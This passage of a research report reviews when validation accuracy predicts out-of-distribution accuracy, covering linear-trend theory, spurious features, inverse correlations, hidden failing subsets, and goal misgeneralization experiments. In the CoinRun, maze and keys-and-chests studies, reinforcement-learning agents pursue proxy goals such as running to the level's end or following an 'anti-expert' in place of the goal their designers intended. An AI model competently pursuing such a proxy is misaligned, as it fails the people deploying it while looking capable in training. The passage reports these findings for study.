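- The stronger models are right wherever the weaker ones are, but the shift can be of any size. OOD accuracies can then be 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two.
- The shift is as small as the ImageNet one, but the models err independently. OOD accuracies can then be 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The middle model is 16.3 points below the line, and the 60% model has overtaken it.

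When both conditions hold, the inputs form layers of difficulty. The 60% model gets only the easiest layer right, the 70% model adds a second, and the 80% model adds a third. The shift can change each layer's size only moderately, so the middle model can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two.

These guarantees are much looser than the real fits. With dominance probabilities of up to 0.05, Mania and Sra calculate that three such models lie within 4.2 points of some line. The guarantee is weaker still on CIFAR-10, where a few rare groups of inputs became far more common in the rebuilt test, although the measured accuracies there fall almost perfectly on a line. They also question whether the probit scale has any deep meaning, since a linear fit on that scale gives an R² of 0.998 on ImageNet and a two-piece linear fit to the plain percentages gives 0.997. Most importantly,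 they don't know whether models resemble each other so closely because of the training data, the types of model or something else.

### Later theory

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, prove an exact line for something closer to a neural network. Their model has a hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. In the limit of large networks and datasets,

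OOD error = E₀ + slope × ID error,

and the slope is never negative. It is at least 1 for shifts that make the task harder and at most 1 for shifts that make it easier, which agrees with the slope of 1.69 on the harder CIFAR-10 pictures.

The result requires more hidden units than training examples and no regularization. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that a little regularization barely changes the linear trend, but that having too few hidden units makes it strongly nonlinear. The models on the line differ only in their number of hidden units, and error means squared error in predicting a number. The rule connecting inputs to answers stays the same after the shift, and its direction is random, so it has no special relation to the shift.

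*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) studies how much two such models disagree, which a developer can measure without knowing the right answers. For some sources of randomness in training, plotting disagreement after the shift against disagreement before it gives a line with the same slope as the error line. The intercept can differ, so a developer may be able to estimate the error line's slope from unlabelled data, but not its intercept.

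In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) study when the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy fails. They prove a lower bound on OOD error for a linear model that puts weight on many irrelevant features, when the average shift points against those weights. This is the bad case in the Gaussian model, where θᵀΔ is negative. The bound rises with the number of such features because their small harmful effects add up.

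### A shift that breaks a proxy

A shift can depend on the models even if nobody looked at them when choosing it, because both are connected to the training data. In the Gaussian model, a proxy would be a direction in which the class centres differ during training but not afterwards. Removing that difference moves the centres against the proxy direction. Models that learned the proxy have weight in that direction because it helped them in training, so θᵀΔ is negative for all of them.

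As with the kitchen robots, the accuracies can still fall on a line if all the models rely on the proxy equally. In the example with slope 0.7, if the proxy lowers every OOD probit score by 0.3, the models with 80%, 90% and 95% ID accuracy get about 61%, 72% and 80% OOD. But if the model with 90% ID accuracy ignores the proxy, its OOD accuracy stays at 82%, higher than that of the model with 95% ID accuracy.

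Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When those conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited show the line, so they conclude that these datasets are probably poor tests of whether a model relies on spurious features. If so, many of the clean lines in the literature are weak evidence about what happens when a proxy fails. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* adds that a line over a whole test set can hide coherent subsets where the correlation between the two accuracies breaks down.

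A weaker model that ignores the proxy is right on inputs where the stronger ones fail. For example, a cow detector that relies on grass might have 96% ID accuracy, and one that relies on shape 93%. On 3% of the photographs, mostly of cows away from grass, only the shape model is right. On 6% only the grass model is right, and on 1% both are wrong. Mania and Sra's dominance probability is the 3%, or 0.03, which is well within the range for ImageNet models, so the pair looks ordinary. If the photographs in that 3% become ten times as common and all the others shrink in proportion, the grass model's accuracy falls to 69% while the shape model's rises to 95%.

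## When does a better validation score stop predicting better results, or predict worse ones?

The explanations for the linear pattern assume that a shift has no special connection to the features that models rely on. If the shift weakens or reverses a feature that was useful in training, the validation score can stop predicting OOD accuracy or rank the models in the wrong order. Researchers have found both outcomes in real data but disagree about how common these outcomes are.

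### Two features and four detectors

Suppose a cow detector receives two numbers for each photograph, one for how cow-like the animal's shape is and one for how much grass surrounds it. The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for any other animal. Shape, the core feature, equals y plus random noise, and grass, the spurious feature, equals 1.5y plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, so grass predicts the label better in training.

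A linear detector with weight a on shape and weight b on grass answers "cow" if the weighted sum is positive. As in the Gaussian model, its accuracy is

Φ((a + b·m) / √(a² + b²)),

where m is the mean of the grass feature. In training, m is 1.5. Suppose that in the new photographs the cows stand on beaches and the other animals stand on grass, so that m becomes −1.5. The last column of the table shows a milder shift, in which m falls only to 0.5.

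| Detector | Weights (shape, grass) | ID accuracy | OOD, grass reversed | OOD, grass weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Equal weights | 1, 1 | 96.1% | 36.2% | 85.6% |
| Best weights for ID data | 1, 1.5 | 96.4% | 24.4% | 83.4% |
| Grass only | 0, 1 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 69.1% |

The shape detector has the lowest validation score, nine points below the next one, but it is the only detector that still works after the reversal. The other three then do worse than guessing. More photographs from the same source would not help, because standard training moves towards the weights with the highest ID accuracy, 1 and 1.5, and extra data would bring it closer to them.

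Even a little reliance on grass lowers OOD accuracy. A detector with weight 1 on shape and 0.25 on grass has 90.9% ID accuracy and 72.8% OOD accuracy. It scores about seven points higher than the shape detector in validation, but about eleven points lower after the reversal.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes text classifiers that behave similarly. It compares standard training with invariant risk minimization, a method that trains on several sources and looks for features whose relation to the answer is the same in all of them. The experiments combine three text datasets with three kinds of shortcut, and the OOD test inverts the shortcut. In all nine combinations, standard training had higher ID accuracy, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, and lower OOD accuracy, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. A developer who chose between the two methods by validation score would have picked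 the one with lower OOD accuracy every time. However, the experimenters inverted the shortcuts deliberately, so we can't infer from these results how often such a reversal happens by itself.

### How much the feature has to change

When grass only becomes a weaker clue, with a mean of 0.5, the three detectors that use shape all score between 83% and 86%. The validation winner then scores about two points below the best of the four. Ignoring grass barely helps, because grass still provides some evidence.

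The shape detector overtakes the equal-weights detector only when m falls below 0.41, and the detector with the best ID weights when m falls below 0.54. If grass loses all connection to cows (m = 0) without the correlation reversing, the equal-weights detector scores 76.0% and the one with the best ID weights scores 71.0%, well below the shape detector's 84.1%. Tripling the noise in the grass feature while m stays at 1.5 has a similar effect, lowering their scores to 78.5% and 76.0%. Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression: adding a spurious feature lowers ID error but raises OOD error if the feature's noise level changes enough between the two distributions.

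*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by Olawale Salaudeen, Nicole Chiou and Sanmi Koyejo, states the condition more generally. A test can separate models that rely on spurious features from those that don't if the spurious correlation reverses after the shift or its signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough. They and a fourth researcher then worked out the full conditions in the paper on "misspecified" benchmarks.

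Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about that work, explains that a benchmark is misspecified as a test of robustness to spurious features if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the OOD data. The milder cow shift is an example, since the equal-weights detector beats the shape detector there. The article contrasts such benchmarks with a medical dataset in which images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A model that looks for the tube could miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient, who needs the diagnosis most.

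Salaudeen and colleagues audited datasets from two popular collections, DomainBed and WILDS (which includes the satellite, wildlife and tumour images). They list the few that don't show accuracy on the line, and suggest building new benchmarks around natural interventions such as a pandemic, which changes many background conditions at once without any researcher arranging it.

The word "misspecified" is arguably unfair to these datasets. If grass still helps on the new photographs, a detector that uses it is making good use of the evidence, and a benchmark that rewards this is measuring OOD accuracy correctly. That is enough for a developer who only wants high accuracy under a similar shift. But the benchmark doesn't show which models would fail if the grass stopped being informative, which a developer needs to know to tell a proxy goal from an intended one.

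If models in the audit differ in how much they use a spurious feature and still fall on a clean rising line, the shift probably doesn't penalize that feature. A missing line doesn't establish that the shift does penalize it, because measurement error or nearly equal ID accuracies across models can also produce that result.

### Tumour images from five hospitals

Camelyon17 is a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The task is to detect tumour tissue, and the OOD images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance level) to about 95%. A developer who chose among these models by validation score could have picked one that did no better than guessing on the new hospital's images.

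*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) also treats Camelyon17 and the wildlife-camera images as datasets without a strong linear correlation, unlike the rebuilt ImageNet test and the satellite images. The type of shift seems to matter a lot. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), image classifiers trained with different hyperparameters had similar ID accuracy but very different OOD performance. ID accuracy predicted OOD performance weakly and inconsistently when the shift changed the set of classes. When the shift only corrupted the images, such as by adding noise or altering brightness, ID accuracy was the best predictor, though not a fully reliable one.

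Teney and colleagues looked on Camelyon17 for an inverse correlation, which would be worse than a wide spread. They started with ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network, a linear classifier that turns the network's internal features into an answer. They then retrained that layer from ten random starting points for one to ten epochs (passes through the data), which gave 1,000 classifiers from standard training.

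For nearly all ten networks, models trained for more epochs had slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The random starting points made little difference. But the ID accuracies covered a narrow range, and for some networks the decline in OOD accuracy was visible only in enlarged plots.

To get a wider range of classifiers, Teney and colleagues trained 24 copies of the last layer at a time and gave them an incentive to differ. The training process minimized

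classification loss + λ · diversity loss,

with λ = 10. For each image, they computed the gradient of each copy's output, a list of numbers showing how strongly the output responds to each internal feature. The diversity loss adds up the dot products of these gradients over all pairs of copies. If two copies respond to the same features in the same way, their dot product is large and the loss goes up, so training pushes the copies towards different features. This produced another 24,000 classifiers.

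When the plots included these classifiers, OOD accuracy for several of the networks clearly rose with ID accuracy at first, peaked, and then fell as ID accuracy kept rising. A developer who chose the classifier with the highest validation score would have picked one with lower OOD accuracy than the peak. The pattern was less clear for some networks. Few developers would train candidates with a diversity loss, but the same trend appears in a weaker form among checkpoints from standard training, which developers do ordinarily choose between.

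The trade-off applies to choosing among models of one kind trained on one set of data. Teney and colleagues don't regard it as a limit on what is possible, because the best published methods for Camelyon17 beat all of these classifiers both ID and OOD by building in knowledge about the task.

### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues then tested five more datasets without the diversity method. They trained standard models with ordinary techniques, such as balancing the classes, used ten random seeds for each setup, and recorded both accuracies after every epoch. Four of the five datasets showed an inverse pattern to some extent:

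- **Research abstracts.** The models sorted paper abstracts into 172 subject categories, and the OOD abstracts came from a different period. There was a clear trade-off both between epochs of one training run and between training methods.
- **Waterbirds.** This synthetic dataset shows two kinds of bird on two kinds of background, and the link between bird and background reverses in the test data. The trade-off was again clear.
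- **CivilComments.** The models labelled online comments as toxic or not. When Teney and colleagues trained the whole network, the two accuracies usually peaked at different epochs. When they trained only the last layer, the trade-off was minimal.
- **Yearbook portraits.** The correlation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

The exception was a set of hospital records used to predict whether a patient would soon be readmitted. In these records, balancing the classes improved both ID and OOD performance, and selecting models by OOD performance would have helped only marginally.

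Waterbirds is close to the cow example by design, and its OOD score is the accuracy on the worst of four combinations of bird and background. The research abstracts are stronger evidence because the only shift is the passage of time. They show that an inverse pattern can appear even when nobody has deliberately reversed a feature.

Developers often stop training at the epoch with the best validation score. On the abstracts and waterbirds datasets, that epoch clearly differed from the one with the best out-of-distribution score, so developers who stopped there would miss the checkpoint that generalized best.

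### Why earlier studies may have missed it

Wenzel and colleagues found no systematic inverse correlation in 172 ID-OOD pairs, but Teney and colleagues argue that the earlier studies examined too narrow a range of models. To demonstrate this, they replotted their own Camelyon17 results with all ten networks on one plot, keeping only the classifiers from standard training with exactly ten epochs. The downward trends disappeared, leaving the same vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

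Part of the explanation is that the ten networks differ in overall OOD accuracy, so pooling them hides a trend visible within each network. Most earlier studies varied the architecture, which may not add much variety because different architectures often learn similar features from the same data.

A more serious problem is that selecting models by ID accuracy before measuring the correlation can reverse its sign. Across all four cow detectors, the correlation between ID accuracy and OOD accuracy after the reversal is −0.82. The shape detector is the only one that works after the reversal, but it has by far the lowest validation score, so a researcher who kept only models with at least 90% ID accuracy would drop it. Across the remaining three, the correlation is +0.88, because the grass-only detector is the worst of them on both measures. The researcher would then conclude that higher ID accuracy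 predicts higher OOD accuracy.

Teney and colleagues point to published studies with this flaw. In one, the researchers tuned every method for ID performance and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. But their ID accuracies were all between 98% and 99%, and they could hardly have found a correlation in such a narrow range. In another, the researchers compared how well different architectures perform on unfamiliar data, but discarded every model whose ID performance was below the maximum, so they could not have detected an architecture that gains OOD accuracy while losing some ID accuracy.

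The same problem affects a developer's own records. If a company has always kept the checkpoint with the top validation score and deleted the others, it can't tell from its archive whether a lower-scoring one would have generalized better.

### Fitting wrong labels

Spurious features alone do not always reverse the trend. In experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, it reversed only when the data had both spurious features and wrong labels.

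The experimenters first trained small neural networks to tell whether handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset were below five. They gave each digit a colour that partly predicted the answer, and they made some of the training labels wrong at random. They trained the networks until they fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and answer. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

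The second experiment used satellite images, with an artificial link between the region of the world and the type of object in the picture. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks that varied in architecture, width and training settings. They compared three situations:

- With each label corrupted with a probability of one half, networks that fitted all the training labels showed an inverse correlation.
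- With clean labels, networks that fitted all of them showed a positive correlation.
- With corrupted labels again, networks that didn't fit all of them showed a positive correlation, though a weaker one than with clean labels. Some of these had stopped training early, and others were narrower or had stronger regularization.

A wrong label contradicts the core feature, so to reproduce it a network has to use some other detail of that particular image, such as a patch of background. Each memorized error adds a little weight on details unrelated to the task. These weights do little damage on ID data, but the lower bound of Sanyal and colleagues concerns weights of this kind.

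For an input that a linear classifier correctly puts in the positive class, the bound puts the probability of an error after the shift at no less than 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Here k is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of its weights on them. γ is the average strength of the shift against those weights, σ is the shift's random spread, and C is the largest margin by which the classifier accepts any input. The bound applies when C is at most kτγ. If τ, M and σ are all 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 10, a classifier that uses 25 irrelevant features has an error probability of at least 12%. This lower bound rises to 71% with 40 features and to over 99.9% with 100.

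More training data can lower OOD accuracy when some labels are wrong, because it gives the model more errors to memorize. If 1% of labels are wrong, a dataset of 1,000 examples contains 10 errors, and one of 100,000 contains 1,000. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulation with a linear model, adding data always raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong.

Few developers would knowingly train on data in which each label had been corrupted with a probability of one half, so the satellite result is better evidence of how an inverse correlation can arise than of how often it does. In these experiments, the inverse correlation appeared only among models that had fitted every wrong label, which developers can check for in their own models.

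### Subsets hidden inside a clean line

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* describes OODSelect, a method that Salaudeen and four other researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed to search for the subsets that a strong overall correlation can hide.

The researchers first train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data. They record in a large table which OOD examples each model gets right. The method then looks for a subset of S examples that makes the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible. Checking every subset is out of the question, so each example j gets an adjustable weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and an optimization algorithm minimizes

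correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. All accuracies are on the probit scale, and the search does not change the models.

One of the paper's main examples is Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs in which the training images come from cameras at three locations and the OOD images from a fourth. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 0.89 across all 6,122 OOD images, but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. Images outside this subset resemble the training data, with one showing a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight, while those inside it include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures.

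In the chest X-ray task, models were trained on images from four sources to detect any abnormality, then tested on images from a fifth, the OOD source. The correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 OOD images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest region. A hospital that chose the model with the best average accuracy could have chosen a worse one for those patients.

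For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The figures come from the paper's appendix, which reports a correlation of −0.46 for the 55,000 X-rays, weaker than the one in the main text. The last column gives the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models because it depends only on the order of the models.

| OOD test set | Correlation, whole set | Subset size | Share of set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
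|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday photographs) | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

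### Would such a search always succeed?

One objection is that a search through thousands of images is bound to find a subset on which better models do worse. Even if the better models failed only by chance, they would get some images wrong that weaker models got right.

The MIT researchers' best answer is that they tested each subset on models they hadn't used to find it. They used 60% of the models to find the subset, 20% to tune the method and the last 20% to measure the correlation. If the search had only picked up chance errors, there would be no reason to expect a negative correlation in new models. Related networks could share quirks, so the researchers repeated the test using entirely different architecture families to find the subset and to measure the correlation. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusions held.

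They also drew random subsets, which mostly kept the positive correlation of the full set once they contained more than a few dozen examples, so looking at fewer images isn't enough to reverse the trend. Picking the images that look least like the training data didn't reproduce the inverse correlations either, so a developer couldn't find the images behind the reversal just by looking for unusual ones.

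A further control tests whether the method merely collects difficult or mislabelled images. Mislabelled images are a concern because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and so be marked wrong. The researchers selected the images that the most models got wrong, and report that the correlation on these was near zero. The X-ray results make this control less convincing. For the 1,000 hardest X-rays the correlation is exactly zero, probably because no model got any of them right, so there was no variation to correlate. For the 2,500 to 10,000 hardest, it is between −0.30 and −0.44.

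Another of the paper's experiments gives better evidence against mislabelling. The researchers tested vision-language models that they hadn't trained on the ID data on the same subsets. If wrong labels were the main cause, the better vision-language models should also have scored lower on these subsets. Instead, the correlations were strongly positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. This suggests that the inverse pattern has to do with what the other models learned from the ID data. The researchers caution that the result doesn't show that vision-language models are robust, since both sets of images may have been equally new or equally familiar to them.

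The PACS results are also some evidence against the objection that the search can always produce an inverse correlation. In this dataset, models train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches. Among the 3,929 sketches, the search found only a small subset with a barely negative correlation, and the rank correlation there was positive. This suggests that not every shift contains a large group of images on which the better models do worse.

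Even with the controls, a correlation shows how consistently accuracy on a subset falls as ID accuracy rises, but not how far it falls. Suppose a subset contains 50,000 images that every model gets right and 5,000 on which a model's accuracy is 100% minus its ID accuracy. A model with 70% ID accuracy scores 93.6% on the subset, and one with 90% scores 91.8%. The correlation is perfectly negative, although the second model does worse on only 5,000 of the images and scores less than two points lower overall. The subset sizes in the table are therefore upper limits on the number of images where models with higher ID accuracy do worse.

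For model selection, the rank correlation matters more than the ordinary one, and it is less negative. On the subset of 1,000 Terra Incognita images, it is only −0.22, while the ordinary correlation is −0.77. At hospital 5 in Camelyon17, it is positive for most subset sizes. The chest X-rays are the most convincing case because both correlations are below −0.8 for nearly all subsets of 1,000 to 50,000 images.

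It is also hard to say what the images in a subset have in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% in the full set. The subset also differed from the full set in the proportions for sex, race and the presence of medical devices. These differences are statistically significant but modest, and most of the other datasets lack this information. The researchers asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

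### How common are inverse correlations?

Nobody has a good estimate of how often a better validation score predicts worse OOD results. Wenzel and colleagues found no systematic case of this in 172 dataset pairs, while Teney and colleagues found cases in five of their six datasets. Neither set of datasets is a fair sample of the shifts that deployed models encounter. Teney and colleagues took theirs from research on OOD generalization, where people collect examples of failure, and their count includes small trade-offs like the one in the yearbook portraits. Wenzel and colleagues used more datasets but a narrower range of models.

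The answer can depend on which models are compared, even when the data stay the same. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found no usable linear trend, and Teney and colleagues found that, within single networks, out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. The MIT researchers, whose 944 models ranged from old, small networks to modern ones, found correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 at two hospitals. A developer choosing among checkpoints of one network is closer to Teney and colleagues' situation, so a strong correlation across 944 very different models would give them little reason to trust the validation score.

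The MIT researchers call the positive correlation "often an artifact" of averaging over different kinds of examples in one version of their paper, but in the conference abstract they write only that it "can be an artifact".

Teney and colleagues conclude that developers can't know in advance which pattern a new task will show. They recommend tracking performance on several distributions during development, along with the model's answers on representative test cases, instead of relying on a single score.

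## How closely do goal misgeneralization experiments match the cases where the correlation fails?

The test situations in goal misgeneralization experiments closely match those where the correlation fails. In the best-known experiments, researchers separated the goal from something that had always accompanied it in training, much as photographs of cows on beaches separate cows from grass. The models match less well, because correlation studies compare many models ranging from poor to excellent, whereas these experiments mostly examine a few kinds of well-trained agent.

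### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

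Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels made agents miss it much less often in the test, and randomizing it in more levels helped further.

It is less clear how completely the original agents ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, which it could touch only by accident. Even the agents trained without exceptions missed the visible coin less often than this estimate. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see the coin.

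The proxy is also hard to identify, since "run right" and "go to the end wall" both fit the agents' behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had apparently learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions.

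In another game, the agent was a mouse that had to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and afterwards the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better these agents did with randomly placed cheese, but they kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

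A second maze had no special location. Agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and the test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, so the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape of its old target. In the 102 trials where it could reach the gem without crossing the red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines of any colour, and the training mazes were also consistent with a goal of reaching yellow objects.

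The last game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test levels, keys outnumbered chests two to one, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

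Langosco and colleagues identify two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be diverse enough to give the agent robust capabilities, because agents that see too little variety tend to memorize sequences of moves that don't work in new levels. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but not afterward. These conditions don't guarantee the failure, because whether an agent learns the proxy also depends on which goal is easier to learn. The proxy may be easier because it relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

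### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, so their definition also covers classifiers and language models. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for a wrong one. In training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

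The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always takes a wrong order. The agent kept following it and lost more and more reward, although its input included the reward it had just received. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. Getting stuck does little damage to the score, since an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1.

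*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directed behaviour formally but never define how low the reward has to be for a failure to count as goal misgeneralization. An agent that picks up half the coins could therefore be classified either way. Someone choosing among candidate models can mostly ignore this problem, because they can rank the models without setting a threshold.

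### How many exceptions does training need?

The 2% result in CoinRun might suggest that a handful of exceptions is always enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this more systematically in three small grid mazes modelled on the games above. They sorted the levels by whether these distinguish the proxy from the intended goal:

| Maze | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
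|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the top left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese elsewhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

This sorting of levels is approximate. If walls block the mouse from reaching the cheese, every policy fails equally, so training on that level can't discourage the proxy even though the cheese is away from the corner. In Keys and Chests, a detour for extra keys is sometimes the best move, and the number of objects is only a rough guide to how to sort a level.

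The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training, α, from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested the agents on distinguishing levels alone. One training method, domain randomization, simply draws levels from the fixed mix, which makes it the counterpart of standard training. The other two concentrate on levels with high regret, defined as

regret = best possible return − the agent's return,

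where return is the total reward in an episode, with later rewards counting slightly less. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is reachable but somewhere else. The method called PLR keeps a store of high-regret levels and trains on them again. ACCEL also makes altered copies of the stored levels.

With domain randomization, agents pursued the proxy in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The share a developer needs therefore depends on the task, so CoinRun's 2% is not a general rule.

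The regret-based methods usually needed fewer exceptions. In Cheese in the Corner, they all worked with 1% exceptions, and some with fewer. ACCEL did best when it used an exact calculation of the highest possible return, preventing the failure in all three mazes at every share of exceptions above zero. Developers rarely have such a calculation in practice. When ACCEL estimated the highest possible return from past attempts instead, it did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests, probably because the agents seldom achieved a high return there by chance.

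Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that the ideal version of regret-based training is safe. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable value, then its return under the intended goal is within ε of the best possible for any mix of the levels considered. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level and that the reward is correct even in rare situations.

Longer training helped domain randomization a little. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1%, it gradually stopped producing goal misgeneralization when the researchers trained beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower values of α, even after 1.5 billion steps, it had not reached the level that most of the regret-based methods reached within 200 million.

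### What corresponds to what

Shah and colleagues treat several well-known classifier failures as goal misgeneralization. In one, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, but all the wolf pictures they used had snow in them. The classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow. On this reading, detecting wolves is the intended goal and detecting snow is the proxy. The cow detector that relies on grass is another example by the same reasoning.

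| Correlation studies | Goal misgeneralization experiments |
|---|---|
| core feature, such as the cow's shape | intended goal, such as reaching the coin |
| spurious feature, such as grass | proxy goal, such as reaching the right-hand end |
| photographs in which grass points to the wrong answer | distinguishing levels |
| equal validation scores | equal return on training levels |
| weight on the spurious feature | how much reward the agent gives up for the proxy |

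A test can remove the link between a proxy and the goal or reverse it, so a low score reflects how the test breaks the proxy as well as what the agent learned. Random coin positions in CoinRun remove the link between the coin and the right-hand end, and the agents still picked up some coins by accident. Similarly, if grass carried no information about cows, a detector that used only grass would be right half the time by luck. The anti-expert completely reverses the link between proxy and goal, and the agent that followed it did worse than chance. When the link was reversed in the cow example, the grass-only detector scored 6.7%, also well below chance.

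A proof supports the comparison between equal validation scores and equal training returns. If distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and returns run from 0 to 1, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average, so it loses little when those levels are rare, as in the kitchen example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if training can stop at any policy within ε of the best return, and α is no larger than ε, then training can produce this policy. When the share of distinguishing levels rises to β after training, the policy can fall more than βC short of the best one, where C is the constant in the definition of a distinguishing level.

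For example, if α is 1%, β is 100% and C is 0.5, the policy is within one percentage point of the best in training but loses more than 50 points afterwards. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. How often training produces one depends on the learning algorithm and the task.

How easy a proxy is to learn also matters in both literatures. In the main Cheese on a Dish experiments, the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. Removing the extra copies made even domain randomization fairly robust at small values of α, and adding copies made the failure much more likely. Adding copies is roughly like making grass a stronger clue while the cow's shape stays the same.

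Agents can also rely partly on a proxy, as a detector can put a small weight on grass. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, agents collect apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Some agents trained only on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, but they also collected some apples. Their behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around.

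Averages can hide failures in these experiments, as they can in image classification. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents on 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in different positions. Agents trained with the better methods succeeded for more positions, but some still failed for certain ones, which a single average return would not reveal.

### One low score, two explanations

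OOD accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model is competently pursuing a proxy or has become incompetent. Suppose two agents each reach the cheese in 10% of the test mazes. In the other mazes, one walks straight to the corner where the cheese was during training, and the other bumps into walls. Both would appear at the same height on a scatter plot of OOD accuracy against in-distribution accuracy.

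Selecting by OOD score could favour an incompetent agent, because one that gets stuck near the top of the map scores higher than one that skilfully follows the anti-expert. The stuck agent's higher score would not be evidence that it had learned the intended goal, though it may still be the better choice for a developer who has to deploy one of the two as it is.

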